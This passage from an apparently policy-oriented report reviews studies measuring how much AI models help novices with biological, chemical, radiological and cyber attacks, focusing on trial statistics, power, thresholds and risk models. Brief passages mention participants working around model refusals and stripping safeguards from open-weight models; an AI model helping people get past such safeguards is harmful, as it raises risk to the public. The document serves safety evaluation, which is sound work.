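The AI group sent an average of 23 requests a day, but both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models helped them, while the control group became more convinced that AI would have helped. Hong and colleagues suggest that video teaches some hand skills better than text does. Novices gain far more from AI on computer tasks, which don't require those skills.

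### Statistical power and the number of people needed

Statistical power is the chance that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. It depends on the number of participants and on how often they succeed, which the planners have to guess before the trial starts. Hong and colleagues based their guesses on pilot simulations.

| Core task | Expected without AI | Expected with AI | Actual without AI | Actual with AI |
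|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| DNA assembly | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The researchers expected AI to help most with DNA assembly, the one task where the AI group did worse. If their guesses for all three tasks had been right, the trial would have had a 90% chance of detecting the difference with about 75 people per group.

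Outside forecasters also expected more success. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict them (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was 12% without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, came closest, at 8% and 16%. Domain knowledge was a poor guide to what novices could do, so planners can't rely on expert opinion to set the size of a trial.

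With the actual success rates, the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 6.6% success rate means odds of 0.071, and doubling those odds gives a success rate of 12.4%. If AI had nearly doubled the number of people who finished, the trial would have missed the effect almost two times in three. It had 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3, which corresponds to a success rate of about 17.5%.

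A new trial might aim to detect a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, with 80% power and a two-sided test at the 5% level. The standard formula for the number of people in each group is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [ p0(1 − p0) + p1(1 − p1) ] / (p1 − p0)²

where p0 and p1 are the success rates without and with AI, z₁ is set by the false-alarm rate and z₂ by the power.

1. For a two-sided 5% test, z₁ is 1.96. For 80% power, z₂ is 0.84. Their sum is 2.80, and its square is 7.84.
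2. The variation in the control group is 0.066 × 0.934 = 0.0616, and in the AI group it is 0.132 × 0.868 = 0.1146. Together they make 0.1762.
3. The difference between the rates is 0.066, and its square is 0.004356.
4. The number per group is 7.84 × 0.1762 / 0.004356, or about 317.

The trial would need about 634 people, roughly four times as many as took part. The 2026 guidelines recommend a stricter 0.5% false-alarm rate for new claims, which raises z₁ to 2.81 and the number of people needed per group to about 540.

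An easier task needs fewer people. The same formula gives these numbers for detecting a doubling:

| Success without AI | Success with AI | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% | about 317 |
| 10% | 20% | about 196 |
| 20% | 40% | about 78 |
| 30% | 60% | about 39 |

A trial designer can therefore get a more precise result by choosing an easier task, giving people more time or measuring how many reach an intermediate step. Each option makes the trial less like the complete task that matters for safety. Very hard tasks are still useful for detecting a large change. If a model raised the success rate from 1% to 30%, roughly 20 people per group would probably be enough to detect it.

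### The Los Alamos pilot and the case against significance tests

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a much smaller trial run by Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to carry out a routine three-day procedure with bacteria. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five had only the internet. Each person had up to two attempts.

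On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI finished, compared with one of the five without. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in the AI group's favour would occur about one time in four. After two attempts, four people with AI and three without had finished. A final chemical test found the expected product for three people with AI and two without.

When participants in the pilot got stuck, an expert also helped them, for example by helping to write a better request to the model, and gave brief guidance before a second attempt. This kept people moving through the procedure but narrowed the gap between the groups that the trial was meant to measure, so the Los Alamos team warned against treating the control group's fairly high success rate as accurate.

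Watching people work was more informative than the counts. In earlier sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak. It often told them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button, and many found its voice distracting and went back to text. The o1 model largely avoided these mistakes, but its long answers slowed people down.

The Los Alamos team rejected formal hypothesis tests because they thought that people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and that the outcome is too hard to measure. They recommended dividing a procedure into segments, so that people who fail one can still attempt later ones, and recording the number and type of mistakes in each. They pointed out that regulators did not yet need a single yes-or-no answer from such studies.

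The argument about differences between people is weak. Random assignment spreads those differences across the groups, and a larger trial averages them out, as medical trials do with patients who vary just as much. The differences mean the trial needs more people, but they don't make it meaningless. The argument about regulators doesn't apply to a body that has to assign tiers.

The larger trial supports keeping detailed records, because a simple count of completions would have missed the faster progress in the AI group and the errors that held people back at DNA assembly. Unlike success rates, records of individual mistakes would also help explain why two trials gave different results.

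Instead of a power calculation, the Los Alamos team suggested, as a rule of thumb, that the size of the AI group should be about the inverse of the probability that an attacker would give up after a failure. If a determined attacker gives up 1% of the time, the group should have at least 100 people, so that the trial can detect successes that occur about once in a hundred attempts. But with 100 people and a true success rate of 1%, there would still be no successes about 37% of the time (0.99^100).

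The team also wanted tasks so difficult that almost nobody in the control group could finish, because a trial can't detect uplift if most people succeed anyway. But the larger trial's tasks were harder than planned, and success rates in both groups were so low that there was little to compare. The right difficulty depends on the effect a trial is meant to detect, so designers need to run a proper pilot before they set it.

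### How the trial compares with the 2026 guidelines

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* takes nearly the opposite view from the Los Alamos team. Its 33 guidelines set strict limits on false alarms and require researchers to calculate the necessary sample size in advance. They also ask researchers to treat statistical evidence as a matter of degree, report the size of every effect, and collect chat records and interviews. Most of what the Los Alamos team wanted could therefore fit inside a conventional trial.

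The Active Site trial follows many of the guidelines. The researchers registered their plan, hid group assignments from the people scoring samples, logged participants' use of AI and the internet, and included everyone they had assigned to a group in the analysis. The trial departs from the guidelines in several ways that matter for the result.

- **Balancing the groups.** The guidelines recommend measuring knowledge of the field and of AI first, then dividing people by those measures before the draw. Hong and colleagues divided them only into morning and afternoon sessions, to make room in the laboratory.
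- **Fixing the AI system.** The guidelines advise researchers to keep the same model version throughout. Participants in the trial gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, in the final week. The result describes a changing mixture of models, so nobody can assign it to any one of them.
- **Planning for a small effect.** Where earlier evidence is lacking, the guidelines suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. At 80% power and the 0.5% false-alarm rate, that means about 170 to 300 people per group, at least twice as many as the trial had.

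Even 300 people per group would be too few to detect a doubling of a 6.6% success rate at that false-alarm rate. The guidelines' advice suits tasks that a fair number of people can complete, so a listing body would have to adapt it when success is rare.

Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines makes trials more reliable. Their developers call them a starting point for a standard and say they need expert review and pilot testing before they inform governance. A treaty could still require some of the better-established practices now, such as registering the analysis plan and hiding group assignments from the people who score the results, because medical researchers have relied on them for decades.

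Trials also have to resemble the situation they represent, and this one differed from it in several ways. Participants did not have to obtain materials or equip a laboratory, which made success easier than it would be for a real attacker. The eight-week limit had the opposite effect, because a real attacker could take longer. Participants chose which tasks to work on and when, and some tasks became available later than others, so the results for individual tasks mix the effect of AI with the effects of timing and choice.

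### Repeating trials as models change

In lessons published by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, one of the people who ran the trial says the main problem was how long it took. The trial required more than a year of dedicated work from four people, while companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new frontier models appeared while the trial was running.

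METR therefore proposes running large trials about every six months, with several models in each, and using cheaper computer tests for individual releases in between. The trials would show how far the computer tests can be trusted. The Los Alamos team similarly suggested using a few large trials to find exactly where AI helps people, then building tests for those points, which researchers could run on every new model.

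Trials every six months would work only if developers could correct a release afterwards. If a trial shows that a closed model gives more help than expected, its developer can strengthen the safeguards, so a few months of higher risk may be acceptable. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so a treaty that relied on periodic trials would need a separate rule for these models, such as requiring a trial before publication.

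METR sees the shortage of people who can run such trials as the main barrier, and expects trials of expert teams to be considerably harder. Money is a smaller obstacle. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with METR's estimates of $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading biology question sets. If the cost rose in proportion to the number of participants, the 634-person trial calculated above would cost nearly $8 million. It would probably cost less, because much of the expense is in designing and piloting the tasks.

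METR also warns that trials may understate what a model can do. Participants may be slow to learn how to use it, and other companies may take months to build tools that make it more useful. METR advises developers to prepare safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, since recent filters for weapons-related requests probably took months to build.

Parry and colleagues asked their panel of forecasters for the probability that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3% before the panel saw the trial's results and 0.2% afterwards. The forecasters then imagined a repeat of the trial in which 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without, and put the risk at 0.7%, roughly double their estimate before the results. These are opinions about an event with almost no track record, but they are among the few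 attempts to quantify the link between uplift and risk.

Active Site has said it will repeat the trial, but as of early October 2026 nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with novices that used a 2026 model. Parry and colleagues' panel expected 7% of people with AI to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. If success without AI stayed at 6.6%, a trial would need about 62,000 people per group to confirm a rise to 7%. The panel's forecasts may be too low this time, since AI models have often improved on computer tests faster than forecasters expected.

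## Reading studies built on written plans and computer tasks

In most uplift studies, participants write a plan that experts grade, or answer difficult questions on a computer. Few studies involve laboratory work. These proxy tasks are popular partly because they are quick enough for a company to run between finishing a model and releasing it. Participants could spend up to 156 hours on the laboratory trial with novices, compared with 6 to 10 hours on a large planning study that Amazon published in 2026.

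Researchers also cannot safely or lawfully ask volunteers to make a real weapon. International conventions ban the development of biological and chemical weapons, and many countries have made it a crime. The laboratory trial used harmless materials instead, but that approach is harder to extend to radiological or nuclear weapons. A planning study can cover all of these fields with one method.

Studies of written plans don't test whether the plans work. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, their account of the Amazon study, that experts can only project how a plan would turn out. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Such projections can be far off, as the virologists' forecasts for the laboratory trial were. A plan also doesn't show whether its author would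 notice a failed step.

### Early planning trials at RAND and Anthropic

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, ran a red-team study at RAND, in which researchers played the attackers. Twelve three-person teams, or "cells", each planned an attack in one of four fictional scenarios. In every scenario, one cell had only the internet and two cells also had a language model. Three extra cells, all with a model, tested other mixtures of experience, for a total of 15. Each cell had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan.

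Four biology experts and four security experts scored every plan from 1 to 9 for feasibility. RAND combined the biological and operational scores with a geometric mean, which gives a lower result than an ordinary average when the two scores differ. A plan that scores 9 for biology and 1 for operations gets √(9 × 1) = 3 instead of 5.

RAND found no statistically significant difference between cells with and without a model. Gupta and colleagues report a p-value of 0.64. If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time, which is not the same as a 64% chance that the models were useless. With 4 cells without a model and 11 with one, the study could reliably detect only a very large effect, one that would lift the average cell with a model above about 95% of the cells without one. Mouton and colleagues themselves thought that differences between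 the people in the cells probably mattered much more than access to a model.

Their report nevertheless concluded that planning a biological attack lay beyond the models' "capability frontier", but the test was too insensitive to support so strong a claim. Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the findings should not count as conclusive. The models date from the summer of 2023, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

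Gupta and colleagues report that in Anthropic's 2025 planning trial, novices with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, and those with Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, scored 1.70 times as high. The result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026).

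Each group had only 8 to 10 people. If each had nine, and individual scores typically varied by half of their group's average, the 95% confidence interval around 2.53 would run from about 1.6 to 4.0, which includes the figure for Sonnet 4. The ratio also compares average plan scores, so it doesn't measure how many people would succeed. Anthropic noted in March 2025 that even the best plan in an earlier trial with novices contained mistakes that would have made it fail in the real world.

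Anthropic also ran a laboratory trial with eight people and found no evidence of uplift. That doesn't contradict the planning result, because a trial that small could detect only an enormous effect.

### Novices against experts, and against the models themselves

Zhang and colleagues, from the data company Scale AI, the biosecurity group SecureBio and two universities, tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology tasks, all done on a computer (*in silico*). Ten participants from mostly non-scientific backgrounds took six written tests over two months, alternating between questions with AI and questions without it. The other 47 had a background in science or engineering and could program. Each usually did one longer coding task, either with or without AI. Those with AI could switch between models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The longest task allowed 13 hours.

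The study's headline claim is that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but the interval is labeled an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of roughly 3.5. Multiplying the odds at 5% by 4.16 gives an accuracy of 18%, close to the observed figure, so 4.16 is almost certainly an odds ratio too. Converting the interval the same way gives about 2.4 to 5.3 times the control group's accuracy.

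Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests for which the researchers had an expert score. On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices with AI scored 27.7%, experts 22.2% and novices without AI 5.1%. On a test about handling human pathogens, novices with AI scored 41.3%, experts 31.0% and novices without AI 10.4%. Experts did better in molecular biology, scoring 32.5% compared with 25.3% for novices with AI.

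The comparison with experts favours the novices, because novices had up to 90 minutes for each question and experts had 15 to 30. The experts worked without AI, so the result doesn't show how much the same models would have helped them.

On most tests, the best model did better alone than novices did with AI. On the molecular biology test, the model scored 49.2% and novices with AI scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions on practical research skills, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%. Many novices would have done better by copying one model's answer. The clear exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, on which novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model 21.1%. But some participants found questions from that test posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early, so the result is weak evidence that people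 can improve on what the models do alone.

A long virology design task was the only one of the eight on which AI gave no advantage. People scored 58.2% without AI and 53.4% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups had been given the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that finding it would have been the hardest part. If they are right, a listing body could raise or lower the measured uplift by choosing which documents to give participants.

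The study's main weakness is that only ten people took the written tests. They answered about 400 questions between them, so the researchers could measure their performance fairly precisely. But more questions would not have shown whether those ten were unusually good or bad at using AI. Some participants had experience testing language models, which few novices would have.

The study also reports that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. Language models produced that figure by classifying participants' written comments, and a participant who was refused may not have mentioned it.

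### Amazon's test of material uplift

Amazon's study is much larger and has a numerical rule for deciding when uplift is "material". Amazon invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527 usable "red teams", each apparently one person. Most participants had taken at least one university course in the relevant field but had not completed a degree in it. The nuclear part had no minimum requirement. Each participant played a fictional attacker with a fixed budget and wrote a plan covering several stages, from obtaining materials to avoiding detection.

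Gupta and colleagues divided the participants in each field into three groups:

- a crossover group, which wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second
- a control group, which wrote a plan without the model and then stopped
- a treatment group, which wrote a plan with the model from the start

This design lets researchers compare the treatment group's plans, made from scratch, with the first-day plans of the other two groups. They can also compare the crossover group's revised second-day plans with its own first-day plans. Participants without the model had an ordinary search engine. Four to six experts graded each plan without knowing whether its author had used the model.

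Uplift is material if the gain on at least one measure is statistically significant at the 5% level after correction for multiple comparisons and equals at least 10% of the scale. That means 1 point on an 11-point accuracy scale, or 10 percentage points on an estimated chance of success. Both conditions must hold for plans made from scratch and for revised plans.

Amazon also applied supporting tests. One is whether experts rate at least 10% of outputs as expert-level. Another compares the experts' estimates of a plan's chance of success with how often real plots have succeeded.

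| Field | Outputs rated expert-level | Material uplift | Estimated chance of delivering the weapon (threshold) | Estimated chance of mass casualties (threshold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No | 11% (55%) | 11% (3%) |
| Biological | 19% | No | 7% (26%) | 2.6% (4%) |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes | 23% (7%) | 21% (2%) |
| Nuclear | 26% | No | 8% (17%) | Not part of the task |

Only the radiological field showed material uplift, mainly because of plans made from scratch. The chemical field did not, though it had almost the same share of expert-level outputs. A listing body therefore can't infer uplift from expert praise for a model's answers. In some fields, a search engine may lead people to equally good material.

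The rule is more precise than any adjective, but several of its parts would cause trouble in a treaty. The 10-point minimum suits measures with scores in the middle of the scale, but on measures of rare events it excludes large increases. If a model raised the estimated chance of mass casualties from 1% to 9%, the 8-point gain would not count as material, even though 9% is more than twice the highest historical threshold.

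Requiring both comparisons to pass also makes the rule lenient. In at least one field, the model significantly helped with the kind of work tested in one comparison and significantly hindered the kind tested in the other. Such a field can't pass on the measure where this happens, even though an attacker could use the model only for the work it helps with.

The comparison for revised plans could instead overstate the model's effect. Nobody revised a plan without the model, so any improvement on the second day could come from four more hours of work. A fourth group that revised its plans with only a search engine would separate the model's effect from that of the extra time.

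The correction for multiple comparisons divides the 5% false-alarm rate by the number of comparisons, so with 20 comparisons each would have to meet a 0.25% rate. The chemical field had 45 people in the treatment group and 92 across the two comparison groups. Groups of that size can reliably detect a gain of about 0.5 standard deviations at the 5% rate, but the gain must be about 0.7 at the 0.25% rate. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, a position paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that strict corrections can hide real risks and recommend reporting results with and without the correction.

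Graders with different expertise also disagreed. Technical experts estimated the chance of mass casualties from the biological plans at 2.6%, and security experts at 19.6%. Amazon used the lower figure, which is below the 4% threshold. The average of the two, about 11%, would have exceeded it. Relying on the technical experts for a biological question is reasonable, but a sevenfold disagreement about the same plans shows how uncertain these projections are.

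The thresholds are based on few events. Of 42 recorded radiological plots, 3 led to the release of harmful material, which gives the 7% threshold for delivery. None caused 100 casualties, so Amazon based the 2% threshold on a single case with 50 casualties. Because past radiological attackers usually failed, this field has the lowest thresholds and is the easiest to flag. The 23% for radiological delivery would be far below the threshold for chemical plots.

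Some of the paper's counts don't agree. It describes 46 technical and 32 operational experts, 78 in total, but its conclusion gives 67. The smaller number would be correct if the same 11 people served as both the radiological and the nuclear experts, and the paper mentions that these two panels largely overlapped. The group sizes for the four fields add up to 531 participants, four more than the stated 527. Neither discrepancy would change the results, but a treaty inspector would need to resolve both before accepting the study as evidence.

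Before releasing an unnamed model, Amazon tested it, found that it gave radiological help, and added safeguards. In a repeat test, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. A tier based on the repeat test would describe what the public could get from the model, rather than the underlying ability shown in the first test.

### Why the laboratory gain is smaller

The odds ratio in the computer tests was 4.16, while in the laboratory trial AI multiplied success on a typical task by an estimated 1.42. These figures are on different scales, and the gap between them narrows when they are put on the same one.

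| | Computer tests (Zhang and colleagues) | Laboratory tasks (Hong and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Success without AI | About 5% | 7% to 78%, depending on the task |
| Success with AI divided by success without it | About 3.5 | 1.42 |
| 95% interval for that ratio | About 2.4 to 5.3 | 0.74 to 2.62 |
| Gain in percentage points | About 12 | About 5, averaged over five tasks |

The two intervals overlap slightly, so chance could account for much of the remaining gap. The ratio also has less room to grow when the control group does well. If 55% of people succeed without AI, as in cell culture, the ratio can't exceed about 1.8. The gain in cell culture was 14 percentage points, slightly more than the gain on the computer tests. But this limit doesn't explain the results on the harder laboratory tasks. Only 18% of the control group managed DNA assembly, which left plenty of room for improvement,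 yet the AI group did slightly worse.

Different models are an unlikely explanation, because the two studies overlapped in time and both gave participants OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

The need for hands-on skill doesn't explain the gap well. AI helped most clearly with cell culture, which requires sterile technique and judging the health of cells by eye. It didn't help with DNA assembly, where the models' mistakes were in desk work such as analysing sequences. Among the computer tasks, the largest gain was in a coding exercise about DNA fragments, on which people with AI scored 77.8% and people without it scored 16.7%. A proxy task can therefore cover the same subject as a laboratory task and still predict the wrong result. Manual skill probably matters too, since both laboratory groups found videos more helpful than any model.

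The way people question the models is a more promising explanation. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the questions in biology tests and use the correct technical terms. A novice can paste such a question into a model, but a novice looking at a cloudy flask in a laboratory has to work out what is wrong and then describe it. Novices may also fail to recognise a bad answer, which can lose them a week in a laboratory rather than one mark on a test. In the computer study, participants with AI who claimed to be 100% confident were right only about 45% of the time.

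Repeated attempts may shrink the relative gain too, because people in the laboratory could see when something had failed and try again. Suppose that 10% of people succeed on a single attempt without AI and 30% with it, a ratio of 3. If attempts are independent, 65% of people without AI and 97% with it succeed at least once in ten tries, and the ratio falls to 1.5. A written test that allows one final answer would still give a ratio of 3.

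The participants also differed. Half of the laboratory novices were studying a biological subject, while most of those who took the written biology tests had studied subjects such as English, psychology or film. People who know less have more to gain from a model that supplies facts. No published study appears to have varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

### What a listing body may infer

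A large gain on a proxy task is good evidence that a system removes an obstacle of knowledge or planning, but a listing body can't infer from it how many more people would succeed in practice. Dividing every proxy result by about 2.5, the ratio between the computer result of 3.5 and the laboratory result of 1.42, would be unsafe because that ratio comes from a single pair of studies. Even if the computer result were exact, the laboratory interval would be consistent with any divisor from 1.3 to 4.7. A strong proxy result does justify asking for a laboratory trial, or for precautions until someone has run one.

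A proxy result can also underestimate real uplift. Participants in a laboratory can send a model photographs and ask for corrections as they work, which a written plan doesn't test. Because the models often did better alone than with novices, someone who learned to use them well could gain more than the trial measured. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that every uplift study include three conditions: people alone, the AI system alone, and people with the system. The score for the system alone indicates how much of its ability novices are leaving unused.

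For studies that find no significant gain, Vaccaro and colleagues propose equivalence tests. Researchers first set the smallest gain that would matter, say 10 points. They can then claim that the system gives less uplift than that only if the whole interval around their estimate lies between −10 and 10. A test at the 5% level conventionally uses a 90% interval. An estimated gain of 4 points with an interval of −3 to 11 would be neither significant nor equivalent to zero, and should be labelled "undetermined". Amazon's rule has no such category, so a field that just misses the test gets the same label as one where the model clearly doesn't help.

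Showing that a gain is small takes many people. If the experts' ratings of the plans had a standard deviation of 20 points and the true gain were zero, a study would need about 104 people per group to have a 95% chance of showing that the gain is below 10 points. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that level of power because they consider a missed danger worse than a false alarm. Amazon's treatment groups were smaller, with 35 to 49 people.

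They also propose a ratio as the standard measure of uplift, partly because it has no units and so seems comparable across tasks. The difference between 3.5 and 1.42 is evidence against that comparability, since part of it comes from how often people succeed without AI. They say an infinite ratio, where nobody succeeds without AI and someone succeeds with it, calls for the highest scrutiny. In a trial with ten people per group, one lucky participant could produce an infinite ratio.

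### Calibrating proxies against laboratory trials

A proxy is more useful when researchers know how well it predicts practical work. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest mapping tasks by similarity, then checking whether performance on a proxy predicts performance on nearby tasks. Researchers could run these checks on harmless tasks and cautiously extend the results to dangerous ones. The suggested standard is an R² above 0.25 on tasks not used to build the prediction, meaning the proxy accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in performance. At exactly 0.25, the typical prediction error would still be about 87% (√0.75) of the error from guessing the average every time. That may be enough for deciding which models to test further, but it is very weak support for a legal obligation.

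The most direct way to check how well written plans and computer tests predict laboratory performance would be to include them in a laboratory trial. Before starting work, participants would write a plan or take a test on the task, and experts would grade it without knowing who had AI. The researchers could then compare each person's score with how far they got in the laboratory. A trial with 153 people would give 153 pairs of results at little extra cost, whereas comparing two separate studies gives only one pair. Writing a plan might help people do the task, so the researchers could ask a random half of each group to write one and check whether that half did better.

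Studies that compare plan scores with laboratory progress would need to examine the groups with and without AI separately. A good plan written without AI probably reflects its author's understanding, but one written with AI may reflect only what the model supplied. If plan scores predicted laboratory progress in the control group but not in the AI group, a high score from someone with AI would be weaker evidence of laboratory ability than the same score from someone without it, and planning studies would overstate uplift.

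One trial of this kind would calibrate the proxy for only one set of models. To learn whether larger gains on the proxy go with larger gains in the laboratory, researchers would need to test several models of different strength or run several rounds of trials. The relationship could also change if, for example, a model given live video of a participant's hands helped much more in the laboratory without scoring any higher on a written test.

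## Estimating uplift in cyber attack, persuasion and AI research

Researchers can test cyber attack more directly than biological weapons, because they can build a private computer network and let people or AI systems break into it. This takes the same skills as a real attack, so the proxy task is much closer to the dangerous one. The results are harder to compare with those from biology, though. The laboratory trial with novices counted how many people succeeded, while studies of cyber attack, persuasion and AI research often measure money, time or changes of opinion, and in many of them the AI system works alone.

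### What people gain in simulated attacks

The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to run a trial resembling the biological ones between September 2025 and January 2026. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026), 157 people, half of them with access to AI models, attempted three simulated attacks from start to finish. AI raised the completion rate on the easiest attack by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical skills. Almost nobody finished the two harder attacks, with or without AI.

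Most of these gains were not statistically significant. With about 40 people per group, the 95% interval around an 18-point gain extends roughly 20 points either way, so it includes zero. Among people who finished an exercise, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, but these speedups were not statistically significant either. They may also be underestimates, because they cover only people who finished, and AI may have helped some slower people to finish.

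AI helped novices most with the first questions in each exercise. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that it gave them some basic skills, or the motivation to continue, but did not improve their work equally throughout. The models refused at least one request from half of their users, and about a fifth of all users had to follow up three or more times. A criminal with an open-weight model stripped of its safeguards would not face that delay. The models dated from 2025, so the trial is weak evidence about current ones.

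### Dividing an attack into stages

An attacker has to get through every essential stage, such as gaining entry and then moving through the network, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each stage, given success at the earlier ones. Suppose an attack has four stages with chances of 90%, 80%, 10% and 90%. It succeeds 6.5% of the time. If AI makes the second stage certain to succeed, the overall chance rises only to 8.1%, but if AI instead raises the third stage from 10% to 40%, the overall chance rises to 26%.

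The resources an attack requires are also concentrated in a few stages. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes work by Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), who drew on more than 12,000 real incidents in which attackers used AI. They called a stage a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the attack's total resources, then estimated how much AI reduced the resources needed for each bottleneck.

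Whether an AI system crosses a company's cost or time threshold can depend on whether the threshold applies to one stage of an attack or the whole attack. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), the coding company Magic set its threshold at a tenfold fall in the cost of attacks. OpenAI's 2023 draft framework suggested a high-risk rating if a model more than doubled operators' productivity on key tasks, but OpenAI later dropped this test. Suppose an attack costs $10,000, of which one stage costs $6,000, and AI makes that stage ten times cheaper. The whole attack then costs $4,600, which is about 2.2 times cheaper. The system would meet OpenAI's old test on the stage it improves, but the fall in the cost of the whole attack would be far short of Magic's threshold.

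A simpler approach is to rate each stage by how far AI use has spread. Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, used four levels: no demonstrated effect, research papers only, early real attacks, and large-scale use. They found large-scale use mainly in attacks on people, such as scams, and in the final stage of attacks on computer systems. This scale needs no trial, but it doesn't measure uplift. A stage where AI saves every attacker 5% of the cost would rate higher than one where AI gives a few attackers a new ability. Guo and colleagues also note that most incident reports disclose the final damage but not the steps that led to it.

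### One risk model, from inputs to output

Risk models turn such estimates into expected harm. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine of them, each for a different kind of attacker and target. Every model has the same basic form:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

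*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) gives round figures for a similar model. They illustrate the method and are not meant for making decisions. The last column shows what happens if AI raises the chance of success by 2 percentage points.

| Crime | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Damage per success | Yearly loss | Added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen logins | 80 million | 10% | $10,000 | $80 billion | $16 billion |
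| Ransomware against smaller businesses | 500,000 | 20% | $550,000 | $55 billion | $5.5 billion |
| Ransomware against large companies | 50,000 | 50% | $4 million | $100 billion | $4 billion |

An uplift trial would report the same 2-point gain in all three rows, but the added loss differs by a factor of four.

Murray and colleagues took their no-AI baseline from news reports, police and government agencies, and security companies. They then chose two public tests of AI hacking ability, Cybench and BountyBench, each with 40 tasks, and ranked the tasks by difficulty. For each level of difficulty, experts estimated how the factors in the formula would change if attackers had an AI system that could do tasks up to that level.

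Murray and colleagues invited 43 human experts to assess a scenario of ransomware attacks on small businesses, and nine took part. The scenario had ten factors and five levels of difficulty, so each expert made 50 estimates. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between them. The experts discussed their answers and revised them. A computer then repeatedly drew values from one expert's ranges at a time and multiplied them to produce a range for the yearly loss.

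The process was so slow that Murray and colleagues used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five experts in the other eight scenarios. In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI available in 2025 raised the expected loss. In the other two, espionage by leading states and ransomware against large companies, the expected loss fell. The researchers think it fell partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowered the average. The fall may therefore be an artefact of the method.

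In the ransomware scenario, where the two groups could be compared directly, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because these estimates are multiplied together, the human experts' estimate of the added risk was in some cases more than ten times higher. A listing body that replaced people with simulated experts to save time could therefore move a capability down a tier even though the capability had not changed. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, also describes work on new cyber threats in which simulated experts favoured familiar contexts and different models gave inconsistent answers.

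### How reliable the experts were

Murray and colleagues checked whether the nine human experts knew when to be unsure. An expert whose best guess is far from the group's average has reason to give a wide range, since the others have much the same information. For each expert, they calculated the rank correlation between the width of the range and the distance of the best guess from the average. A correlation of 1 means the expert's ranges always widened as that distance grew, and 0 means there was no relationship.

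The scores ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. Some experts adjusted their ranges sensibly, and others hardly adjusted them at all. One gave an estimate a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. The test doesn't measure whether the experts were right, because all nine could agree on a wrong value. Virologists, for example, overestimated the novices in the laboratory trial. A better test would be to ask the same people to predict results that arrive within a few months, such as the outcome of the next uplift trial.

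The historical baseline is also uncertain. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* compares 27 estimates and leaves out stolen intellectual property because it is hard to measure. A ranking based on its total would therefore underrate espionage.

### From a trial result to a sum of money

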